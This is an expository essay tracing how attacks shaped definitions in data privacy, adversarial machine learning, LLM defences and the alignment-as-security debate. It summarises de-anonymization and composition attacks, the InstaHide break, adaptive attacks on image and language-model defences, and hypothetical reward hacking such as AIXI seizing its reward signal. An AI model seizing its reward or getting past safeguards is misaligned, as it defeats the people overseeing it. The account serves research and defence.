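The first hospital's under-30 group passes for ℓ up to about 2.8. The cancer group passes only for ℓ = 1, which gives no protection. But a varied group can still reveal a lot. Suppose 1% of all patients have a certain virus, and half the people in one group have it. That group is as diverse as possible, because there are only two results, positive and negative. Yet anyone who can work out that a patient is in the group now thinks the patient's chance of infection is 50% instead of 1%.

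The next proposal, t-closeness, requires the mix of conditions in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. This limits what both outsiders and researchers can learn from knowing someone's group. For example, if t is zero, researchers cannot learn from the table that a disease is more common among old people.

k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness each consider one table at a time, which leaves them open to what Ganta and colleagues call a composition attack. Suppose Alice's employer knows that she is 28 and has recently visited two hospitals. The first hospital's table narrows her illness to AIDS, heart disease or a viral infection, and the second's to AIDS, flu, tuberculosis or cancer. If she went to both for the same illness, it must be AIDS. The researchers ran such attacks on two census databases and found all three rules vulnerable. They added that nobody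 had designed the rules for people who appear in several independent releases. But a hospital can hardly keep track of everything that other organisations publish about its patients.

### The Netflix ratings

k-anonymity also requires the publisher to guess correctly which attributes an outsider might know. This is hard enough for medical records and close to impossible for a list of every film a person has rated.

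In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It removed subscribers' names and gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings "probably couldn't identify them reliably", because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

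In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much an outsider would need to know about someone to find their record. Their program scored every record by how well it matched a few known ratings and dates, giving more weight to obscure films because few people have rated them. It reported a match only if the best score was well above the second best. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates that could be off by two weeks, it could single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68%.

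Because Netflix had published only a sample, the program might have matched someone to a stranger's record when their own was missing. Barth-Jones raised the same problem about the voter list. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked for it by deleting the target's record and running the program again, and it usually reported correctly that there was no match. They also used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, which revealed the users' apparent political views.

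Blurring the Netflix data would not have helped much. Most subscribers' records resembled nobody else's, so Netflix would have had to blur them until they were useless for recommending films. Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that there is no fixed set of quasi-identifiers, because anything an outsider knows can help to identify someone.

### Differential privacy

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker can reconstruct almost all of a database if enough questions about it are answered too accurately, even if each answer looks harmless. In 2006 Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith published the definition now known as differential privacy in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

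Let M be a randomised algorithm that takes a database and publishes something about it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can therefore make any result at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the published result would have been almost equally likely whatever that person's record contained.

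Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, satisfies this definition. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have taken an illegal drug. Each person flips a coin in private:

1. If it lands heads, the person answers truthfully.
2. If it lands tails, the person flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

People give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A drug user therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else does with probability 1/4. The ratio between these probabilities is 3, as it is for "no" with the groups reversed, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

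The researcher can still estimate the share p of people who have taken the drug. The expected share of "yes" answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4 = 1/4 + p/2, so if 350 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate for p is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 20%. This estimate is less precise than one based on honest answers, and the researcher needs nearly six times as many people to match that precision.

If the researcher asks the same person twice, with fresh coin flips each time, a drug user says "yes" both times with probability 9/16, compared with 1/16 for anyone else. A user and a non-user are equally likely to give one "yes" and one "no", so the largest ratio that two answers can produce is 9, and ε is now ln 9, or 2 ln 3. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that Alice had taken the drug should raise that estimate to 25% after one "yes" and to 50% after two.

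This addition rule holds for every differentially private algorithm, and it is the answer to the composition attack. If both of Alice's hospitals publish differentially private statistics, the total ε is at most the sum of the two. Ganta and colleagues, who included Smith, cite a proof that the protection holds whatever else the attacker knows. An attacker may learn a great deal about Alice from a voter list or a film website, but a differentially private release can change the odds of any guess about her record by a factor of at most e^ε. The algorithm also cannot publish a table of exact conditions like those in the hospital example, because exact results fail the definition for much the same reason that deterministic ciphers fail IND-CPA.

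The definition leaves several things unprotected. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not he took part. For facts about a family of five together, the guarantee weakens from ε to 5ε. Unless people randomise their own answers, as in the drug survey, whoever collects the data sees all of it.

### Why a definition was possible

k-anonymity was also precise, and a computer can check whether a table satisfies it. Its weakness was that it described the published table, so its value depended on a guess about the attacker's knowledge. The attacks showed what a better definition would have to do. It could not divide attributes into identifying and harmless ones, treat hiding a person's row as enough, or assume that a release is the only one.

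Differential privacy meets these conditions because it is a property of the algorithm, whatever the attacker knows. Such a definition was possible because harm to privacy can be judged against a natural standard, which is what would have happened if the person's data had been different or missing. Anyone can construct that case by editing one row of the database and then compare the algorithm's behaviour on the two versions. By this standard, a person who would have suffered the same harm without taking part has no complaint about the release.

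The Netflix and composition attacks came out two years after the definition, so they could not have inspired it. They still count as a test of it, because it did not have to change in response. Dinur and Nissim's attack is the clearest case of a break leading to the definition, since Nissim worked on both. Breaks alone may not be enough to produce a definition. Researchers have broken many defences against images altered to fool AI systems without agreeing on which alterations a defence should have to withstand.

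### The dispute over the census

US law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, but the Bureau also has to publish detailed counts. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Bureau simulated attacks on its older methods and found those methods insufficient. The Bureau then used differentially private noise after the 2020 census, as it reports in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

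One person can change a count by at most 1, so the standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, however large the count is. If ε is 0.1, the average error is 10. An error of that size is negligible for the population of Texas but can make the figure for a single street useless. People who needed accurate figures for small places objected, and Alabama sued unsuccessfully in 2021.

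Using a slightly relaxed version of the definition, the Bureau chose an ε of 19.61 for the figures that states use to redraw voting districts. This allows about as much privacy loss as answering the drug question 18 times. It is a worst-case bound, and real attackers may learn much less. The definition can't determine whether 19.61 is a better choice than 2 or 40, because that depends on how much people value privacy compared with accurate figures.

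The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, took that choice away in June 2026. It banned "noise infusion" immediately and without asking for public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The Bureau must now "coarsen" its data, or "suppress" them if nothing else will maintain privacy, according to North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026). The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders take the ban to cover both formally private methods and data swapping, an older technique.

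Coarsening and suppression are also the usual ways to make a table k-anonymous. APDU, an association of data users, predicted in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the order would lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both, and said it had already delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely. The two sides can agree on exactly what differential privacy guarantees and still disagree about whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy.

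### InstaHide

The loss of accuracy also troubled people who wanted to train AI systems on private data, such as hospitals with medical scans. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary model classified 94.8% of test images correctly, while one trained with differential privacy got 72% right. In *InstaHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that reached about 90%.

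InstaHide disguises images before anyone trains a model on them. It blends each private image with another private one and several public ones, in random proportions, and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. The designers estimated that the obvious attack, trying every combination of public images, would take about 10^(7(k−2)) steps if each blend contained k images. For k = 6 that is 10^28, or about 2^93.

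To support this estimate, they pointed out that undoing the blend is related to a problem that is hard in the worst case, a relative of the knapsack problem. This argument has the same gap as Merkle's, because a proof that some images would be hard to recover does not show that ordinary photographs would be.

The designers also published *InstaHide Challenge* (2020), which contained 5,000 disguised images made from 100 private ones and ranked attacks by how closely the recovered images resembled the originals.

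In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered recognisable versions of all 100 private images. The random sign flips added no protection, because an attacker can ignore the signs and work with the sizes of the pixel values. The team trained a neural network to tell whether two disguised images shared a private original, with 91% accuracy, then used it to group the images by source and average out most of the disguise. The attack took about 14 hours of computing, most of it preparation that they would not have to repeat. A separate attack exploited a weak random number generator in the challenge.

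Carlini's team had to supply the missing definitions. The strictest is a game like IND-CPA, in which an attacker picks two images with the same label, sees a disguised version of one, and has to tell which image it came from. They proved that a broad class of useful schemes cannot meet this definition. If models can learn many unrelated labels from disguised images, an attacker can train such models and use their predictions to tell the two images apart. The proof did not rule out schemes that meet the weaker standard of stopping attackers from reconstructing images, so the team had to break InstaHide on that standard directly.

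In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues accepted that the attack worked on their challenge but doubted it would work in practice. The attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of images. It also needs the disguised images, while in the use they had in mind, an attacker would see only the updates each hospital sends to a shared model. They also wrote that they had not designed InstaHide to be as strong as encryption methods such as RSA.

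Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, called this moving the goalposts and complained that "InstaHide makes no refutable claims". He argued that differential privacy specifies what an attacker cannot distinguish, whereas the InstaHide paper called its method private without defining the word. That is slightly too harsh, because the revised paper conjectures that attackers would find it hard to tell which disguised images came from the same original, and his own team had refuted that. But the paper did not state how much work an attacker should need, so the designers could call a result a limited attack when Carlini called the same result a complete break. The two sides had agreed in advance on what to recover only in the challenge, which by Carlini's account appeared four months after the designers began presenting the method.

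About a month after Carlini's team released their attack, InstaHide won second place and $50,000 in the Bell Labs Prize, which drew 208 proposals according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. InstaHide's designers told Carlini that the judges had known about the attack. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) later found, in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, that randomly altering the private images before disguising them defeated Carlini's attack, and they then broke that version too.

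## Breaking defences in machine learning, 2013 to 2026

Before he broke InstaHide, Carlini was already known for his work on the problem of protecting image classifiers from deliberately altered pictures. Researchers in that field had been breaking each other's defences for years. They had agreed on what the attacker may do and what counts as winning, which left less room than with InstaHide for dispute about whether a defence was broken.

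### What the attacker may change

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "cat" or "truck". *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two groups independently found, around 2013, that very slight changes to an input could make classifiers fail. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. If the input is a picture, the changed version looks the same to a person as the original.

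Much of the later work uses CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs on which InstaHide's designers also tested their method. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The usual rules are:

1. The attacker gets a complete copy of the classifier, including any defence.
2. The attacker takes a photograph and may raise or lower each colour value by at most 8.
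3. The attacker wins if the classifier gives the altered photograph a wrong label.

If the colour values run from 0 to 1 instead, the attacker may add any change δ for which every |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255. A photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 values under this rule, so there are up to about 10^3,780 possible versions. An attacker can't try them all, but a neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so someone with a copy can calculate which small changes push its answer in a given direction.

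Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Published figures depend on the attack the testers used, so a better attack can lower them.

Few people expected real attackers to respect the limit of 8. The limit is useful because no person has to judge whether an attack succeeded. The change is meant to be too small to affect what a person sees, so a computer only has to check its size and the new label.

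### Three rounds of breaks

Some early defences tried to detect altered pictures instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who did not know the detector existed, attackers who knew how it worked but not its internal settings, and attackers who knew everything. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed, even against an unaware attacker. Against an attacker who knew everything, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

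One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time by altering the digits only about 10% more.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) next examined defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading conference. It covered the nine that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge but had no mathematical proof. Seven of them disrupted the calculations that standard attacks use to find a classifier's mistakes, but did not remove the mistakes. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, before the conference took place.

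One defence's designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Their classifier had kept 32.8% accuracy in their own tests, but the new attack reduced this to zero. Another defence's designers had reported 80% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered pictures. The new attack cut that to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the defence had made the classifier less secure.

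The paper won a best-paper award at ICML, another leading conference. It recommended that designers state a threat model, make "specific, testable claims", and test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

Designers largely took this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that had faced adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team selected 13 defences from the main conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and got past every one. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence.

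Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the designers before publishing. One group did not reply, and the others all accepted that the attacks worked, which is easier to concede when both sides use the same definition of a break.

### Attackers without a stock of survivors

By 2020 these researchers had adopted several of cryptography's habits. They assumed the attacker knows the defence, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. They expected designers to attempt adaptive attacks, and they gave prizes and prominence to people who broke things.

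Cryptographers' attacks, however, have also left them with ciphers they trust. In machine learning, attackers have bypassed more than 50 published defences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). The main defence that still works is adversarial training, and it offers only partial protection.

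One likely reason is that a classifier has no key. A cipher's designer can make attacks harder by lengthening the key, but a classifier's designer has no equivalent method. Athalye and colleagues even argued that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Conferences also kept accepting defences that only their designers had tested. The 13 defences broken in 2020 suggest that Schneier was right to distrust such tests.

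### Adversarial training

Adversarial training repeats three steps many thousands of times:

1. Take some training photographs.
2. Attack the current classifier to find, for each photograph, the permitted change that does the most damage.
3. Adjust the classifier so that it does better on the altered photographs.

In symbols, the designer looks for parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training photographs x with correct labels y, of

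max loss(x + δ, y; θ), taken over every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a large network, so step 2 uses the worst change the attack finds. A classifier trained against a weak attack may therefore have no resistance to a strong one, as happened with the defence that fell from 80% to 30%.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier and could not get its robust accuracy below 47%, consistent with its designers' claim. The method has improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 classifiers from a public leaderboard that applies the same set of attacks to each. The best has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, and the average is 53.44%.

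The best attack-resistant classifier labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary one, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. An attacker can still make it mislabel about a fifth of the photographs that it would otherwise get right.

More computing power raises robust accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues describe a classifier that reached 74% after training on 300 million computer-generated pictures, which took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Its designers projected that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many.

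A newer approach may do slightly better. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a classifier that makes random choices as it runs, without adversarial training. Its designers tested it with a standard set of attacks suited to randomised defences. Some defences that failed in 2018 also relied on randomness, so it would be sensible to wait for outsiders to attack this one.

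No single adversarial example can refute a claim of 75% robust accuracy, because the claim already allows for failures. Jung and Szyller (2026) make this point in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, and argue that averages hide how weak a defence can be at its worst. They deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training photographs, all of which a trial classifier had found difficult. After adversarial training, they tested whether a permitted change to each mislabelled photograph could make the classifier give the correct label. It did for 91.10% of those whose false label the classifier had learned, while an ordinary attack on the same classifier succeeded 36.82% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness, because the attack on a mislabelled photograph pushes the classifier towards what the photograph really shows.

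### Proving that no attack exists

A certified defence proves that no permitted change to a particular photograph can alter the label the network gives it, a claim that a single counterexample can refute. An exact check can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so designers use shortcuts.

One shortcut is to track ranges instead of single values. It starts with the range each colour value can take within the attack limit, then calculates the range of every number in the network's first layer, then the second, and so on. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within that limit can succeed.

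The ranges are usually too wide, because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose a layer copies a value that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts the copy from the original. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers such errors build up until the proof fails, even if no attack exists. Designers therefore have to train networks whose ranges stay narrow.

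Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured what this costs in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They gave a small network adversarial training and then used it to teach a second network of the same design, which they trained to be provable. The table compares both with the figures above and with SortNet, a specialised network. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 rule:

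| Classifier | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct under attack | Proven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 99.5% | – | – |
| Best with adversarial training | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| Melis and colleagues' first network | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Melis and colleagues' provable network | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

The first network resists attack better than the provable one, but in 1,000 seconds the checking software could not prove anything about the first ten photographs for the first network. For the provable network, the last two figures are less than one percentage point apart, so a cleverer attack could hardly lower its robust accuracy. The drawback is that the provable network mislabels nearly half of all photographs even when nobody attacks it.

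SortNet belongs to a family of networks whose structure limits how fast their scores can change. Suppose that moving a photograph by some distance can change the scores by at most L times that distance. If the top score leads the runner-up by m, and we measure distance in the ordinary geometric way, the label cannot change within a distance of

m / (L × √2)

A large lead guarantees little unless L is known and small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappeared after a change of about 0.07, while a network with a limited L was guaranteed to keep its label for changes up to a distance of 0.24. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with a billion parameters. But according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, at comparable distances.

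Certificates can also fail in practice, for a reason similar to the Bluetooth case. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real software rounds numbers and contains bugs. When researchers formally checked one certifier's code, they found flaws that let it certify a network on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though altered digits within the certified distance fooled that network.

### Language models

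Schwinn and colleagues doubted that outsiders would keep breaking defences at the same rate once the field turned to language models, which are expensive to run and hard to attack automatically. Later in 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had been reported to stop almost all attacks. However, most of the team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

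Two of the people who had broken the most defences, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had by then begun to doubt that the field of adversarial machine learning (ML) was studying the right problems. With two colleagues, they wrote *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) for ICML 2026. They argue that the new problems, which involve large language models (LLMs), are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the 8/255 problem, which is still unsolved.

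One of their case studies is machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something. Under researchers' original, exact definition, a model that has forgotten a photograph should be indistinguishable from one that never trained on it. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison. The simplest exact solution is to retrain the model without the photograph.

With language models, developers now aim to remove whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons or the contents of the Harry Potter books. They cannot easily list the documents to leave out of the training data, because a model can learn much of the books' plot from reviews and Wikipedia. They also want the model to remain good at biology and virology, which makes it unclear where the dangerous knowledge ends.

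The problem is harder to solve because the attacker has more freedom. Under the 8/255 rule, the attacker can make only slight changes to the picture. Here the attacker can give the model any text and can also retrain it, and the knowledge is still supposed to stay hidden.

The original definition calls for evaluating a model by comparing it with one that never saw the material, but training a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Testers have to question the model instead, and a model that fails to answer may still contain the knowledge. In tests of harmful output more generally, researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. These judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them.

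Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections. Some researchers welcome the change because they see the 8/255 rule as a toy problem and think the field is finally working on real security. Rando and colleagues agree that attacks on vaguely defined problems are worth demonstrating when the danger is clear. They want each paper to state whether it aims to expose such a danger or to advance scientific understanding, and they recommend small formal problems for the second aim.

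Others argue that language models should be easier to protect, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, whatever the user types, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that pieces of it can look harmless separately. Schwinn and colleagues partly support the optimists. Filters that use a second model to examine the meaning of a text have performed well in tests, whereas the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined could use only tiny changes in pixels.

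Companies also add layers of filters to their models and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users but object that it prevents outsiders from testing the systems properly.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues say this may well be true on average, but that there has been little improvement against the strongest attacks. Their paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument, since a company that mostly faces casual misuse does benefit from better average protection.

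### Simpler problems

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to separate what a model should refuse to do from whether an attacker can change its behaviour. Existing tests often mix the two. Some count copying copyrighted text as a security failure even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it. Those models score badly without being attacked.

They suggest testing one narrow behaviour at a time, such as whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, because this is much easier to check than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would know in advance that a successful input exists, just as they knew that RSA-129 had two prime factors, and anyone could verify a successful attack. Finally, they recommend openly available models, because companies often change their models without notice,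 and nobody can then repeat the experiment.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple problems can mislead. Some image defences that did well against small pixel changes failed when the colours or weather in the picture changed. People testing language models by hand have also found weaknesses that automated attacks missed.

Because the 8/255 rule is precise, breaks were decisive enough that most designers conceded them, and progress could be measured, from 47% in 2018 to about 75% now. But the rule did not make the problem solvable, and the computing power projected for even 90% suggests that more computing power alone will not solve it. Rando and colleagues conclude that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully limited problems, they have little hope with vaguer ones. That may be too pessimistic, because the 8/255 rule gives the attacker a full copy of the model, which a company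 can refuse to provide. Developers who publish their models do not have that option, and a company loses it if someone steals a copy.

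## The dispute over whether alignment resembles security, 2015 to 2026

The 8/255 rule let researchers settle arguments about image classifiers by attacking the classifiers. There is no comparable rule for alignment, which concerns what an AI system is trying to do as well as what it outputs. Since the mid-2010s, some alignment researchers have nevertheless argued that their field should adopt the habits of cryptographers, while others think the comparison is misleading.

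### Why an attacker may not be necessary

Schneier uses the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how a system could fail instead of how it could work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued at length that alignment researchers need something similar. Two pieces set out the case: Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, from a website that carried much of MIRI's explanatory writing, and MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky between a security professional and a philanthropist. The argument goes roughly like this:

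1. A flaw that almost no input triggers is harmless if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who understands the system can go straight to it.
2. The attacker is dangerous because of the search, not the malice. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can find rare flaws.
3. A very capable AI system selects strongly for whatever it pursues, so it will find ways to satisfy its stated goal that its designers did not foresee.
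4. Designers are bad at finding flaws in their own proposals, partly because they would rather not find any.
5. Alignment researchers should therefore presume that a proposal fails until other people have tried hard to break it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with a program that reads one kilobyte at a time, which gives it about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input does so with probability 10^−2,300. At a billion random inputs a second, the first failure would take about 10^2,291 seconds on average, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Someone who has read the code, however, might find a bad input the same day.

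Arbital's example for the third premise is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a numerical reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the reward and use it to train good behaviour. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the reward signal. AIXI would then be working as designed, since it is designed only to maximise that signal.

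Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, provides an example of the fourth premise. He suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Arbital replies that the AI would get more reward by arranging to receive a stream of encrypted zeros and then the key, because the stream looks random until the key arrives and then compresses to almost nothing. Schmidhuber may not have looked very hard for a strategy that would get more reward than science and art.

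Both examples concern an ideal maximiser. The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the history of cryptography supports the fourth, but reasoning about AIXI cannot show that the AI systems people train will behave like it. Most of the later dispute is about whether they will.

### Removing an assumption

Yudkowsky's dialogue distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each of them, from the harder skill of designing a system so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions.

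His example is a file of users' passwords. A programmer worried that someone might read it could encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. But the computer has to find the key, so an attacker who gets far enough into the computer can probably find it too. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because a flaw that exposes two of them is likely to expose the rest. A better solution is to store only a hash of each password. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so it never needs to recover the password. An attacker who steals the file doesn't get anything the system will accept as a password.

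Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. When told that rapid improvement was unlikely, he answered that designers should not have to guess. They could make the system measure its own progress and stop at a set limit until a programmer had checked it. They could also restrict it to methods an operator had approved, so that nobody would have to notice a dangerous method in time to forbid it.

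MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a sequel to the dialogue, considers how much this matters for a completely new kind of system. Someone building a simple internet service can look up the usual defences and use existing software, but the builders of something very novel have to invent their own best practices. Alignment researchers have no method to recommend with a record similar to that of AES, which cryptographers can tell an amateur to use.

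### "Show me what you've broken"

Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* extends Schneier's 1998 advice for amateur cipher designers to alignment researchers. It recommends that they demonstrate competence by exposing technical flaws in existing proposals before trying to solve the whole problem.

MIRI's initiation exercise asked new researchers to write a simple program that would do something useful if run on an impossibly powerful computer or, failing that, one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do. Arbital recommends asking self-described AI safety experts which flaws they have found, preferably in a setting where a flaw can be shown decisively.

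In a comment below the advice, a reader wrote that it doesn't hold in modern cryptography, except perhaps for cipher design, and that it was "at best debatable" for alignment. The best a cipher designer can hope for is that nobody has broken the cipher, but in most other areas, the reader wrote, "we can say much more". Someone replied that breaking a widely used or well-studied system brings great prestige. Both were right, because the reader was talking about evidence that a scheme is secure and the reply was about how people earn a reputation.

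Many cryptographers would agree with the reader about evidence. Goldreich (2006) argues in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that practical systems should rest on clear definitions and rigorous proofs, because designers cannot foresee an attacker's strategy. He was responding to an article by Koblitz and Menezes that criticised security proofs.

One of his examples is the zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers showed that such proofs exist for hard problems if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Years of failed attacks on a particular scheme would have been much weaker support for such a counterintuitive claim.

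Alignment researchers seldom have proofs of this kind, so they have to rely heavily on failed attacks as evidence, as cipher designers do. This is a reason to follow Arbital's advice. But cipher designers have an agreed definition of a break, which alignment researchers lack. Goldreich warns that people who leave their security concerns vague usually find out what they were after a clever attacker has violated them.

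### Whether breaking earns any status

In June 2022 a security practitioner who posts as elspood drew lessons for alignment from more than 20 years of attacking and defending software. Every year, one client's web pages had the same flaw, which let outsiders insert their own code. After each report the client wrote a more complicated filter to block the latest attack, instead of solving the problem by changing how its pages handled users' text. elspood still thought lists of known attacks were worth keeping, because developers had needed many examples before they understood the right fix. Alignment researchers may have to imagine their examples, since the first real one could be a catastrophe.

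elspood had also looked for ways to make whole classes of mistake impossible, and had found them for only about 80% of flaws in web applications. Often they worked by taking something away from programmers. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, disappeared from web applications when programmers could no longer manage memory directly. elspood doubted that AI researchers would accept similar limits.

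The essay went too far in claiming that formal proofs of security are impossible. It cited the halting problem, which shows that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. A reader pointed out, and elspood agreed, that this only rules out a checker that always gives a definite, correct answer. A checker that can also answer "don't know" is still possible, and programmers can rewrite their code until it passes.

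One reader then argued that people gain more from solving alignment than from breaking proposals for it. Whoever solves alignment will be famous, but someone who finds a flaw in a proposal annoys its author and doesn't seem especially talented, because people assume that most proposals are easy to break. The reader had offered $1,000 to anyone who could change the reader's mind, but no one had accepted.

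elspood replied that Yudkowsky had gained much of his standing by breaking other people's proposals, and suggested bounties that keep growing until someone claims them, with a public ranking of breakers. The unclaimed $1,000 is weak evidence in any case. The offer appeared only on the reader's profile page, and another participant had not known about it.

The reader's explanation fits cryptography better than it may seem to. Nobody made a career of breaking the amateur ciphers sent to Schneier. Breaking DES or Merkle's knapsack ciphers brought prestige because other people believed in them. If alignment researchers presume that every proposal is flawed, as Arbital advises, breaking one surprises nobody and brings little prestige. A field that wants to reward people for breaking proposals also needs some proposals that its members are prepared to trust.

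### Training does not fight back

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made the most detailed case against the analogy in 2023, in response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. His central argument was that a defence which stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn to use the ones that work. He considered an alignment method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time close to a full solution, because nothing in the training process adapts to defeat it. Developers train models by gradient descent, which only adjusts a model in many small steps to improve its score.

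Pope also thinks intuitions from security are misleading in machine learning. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can make it insecure, whereas researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss in performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks, add up the changes to their weights, and get one model that does several of the tasks well. Larger models are often more robust, while larger programs are usually harder to secure.

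Pope does not think an aligned AI has to withstand every possible input. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person behave badly, and we don't conclude that nobody has good values. He thinks it matters more that decent people try to stay out of such situations, and he expects that developers can give AI systems a similar preference.

In the comments, a defender of the analogy agreed that gradient descent is not an enemy, but argued that it searches for a program that scores well and may find one that can think about its makers and their safeguards. Developers choose the score and the training data before that happens, so the defender argued that they need a security mindset when choosing them. Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but denied that this possibility makes today's work on training adversarial. The defender suspected that their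 real disagreement with Pope was about how many choices of score and data lead to a misaligned system. That depends on how training works, so it cannot be resolved with lessons from cryptography.

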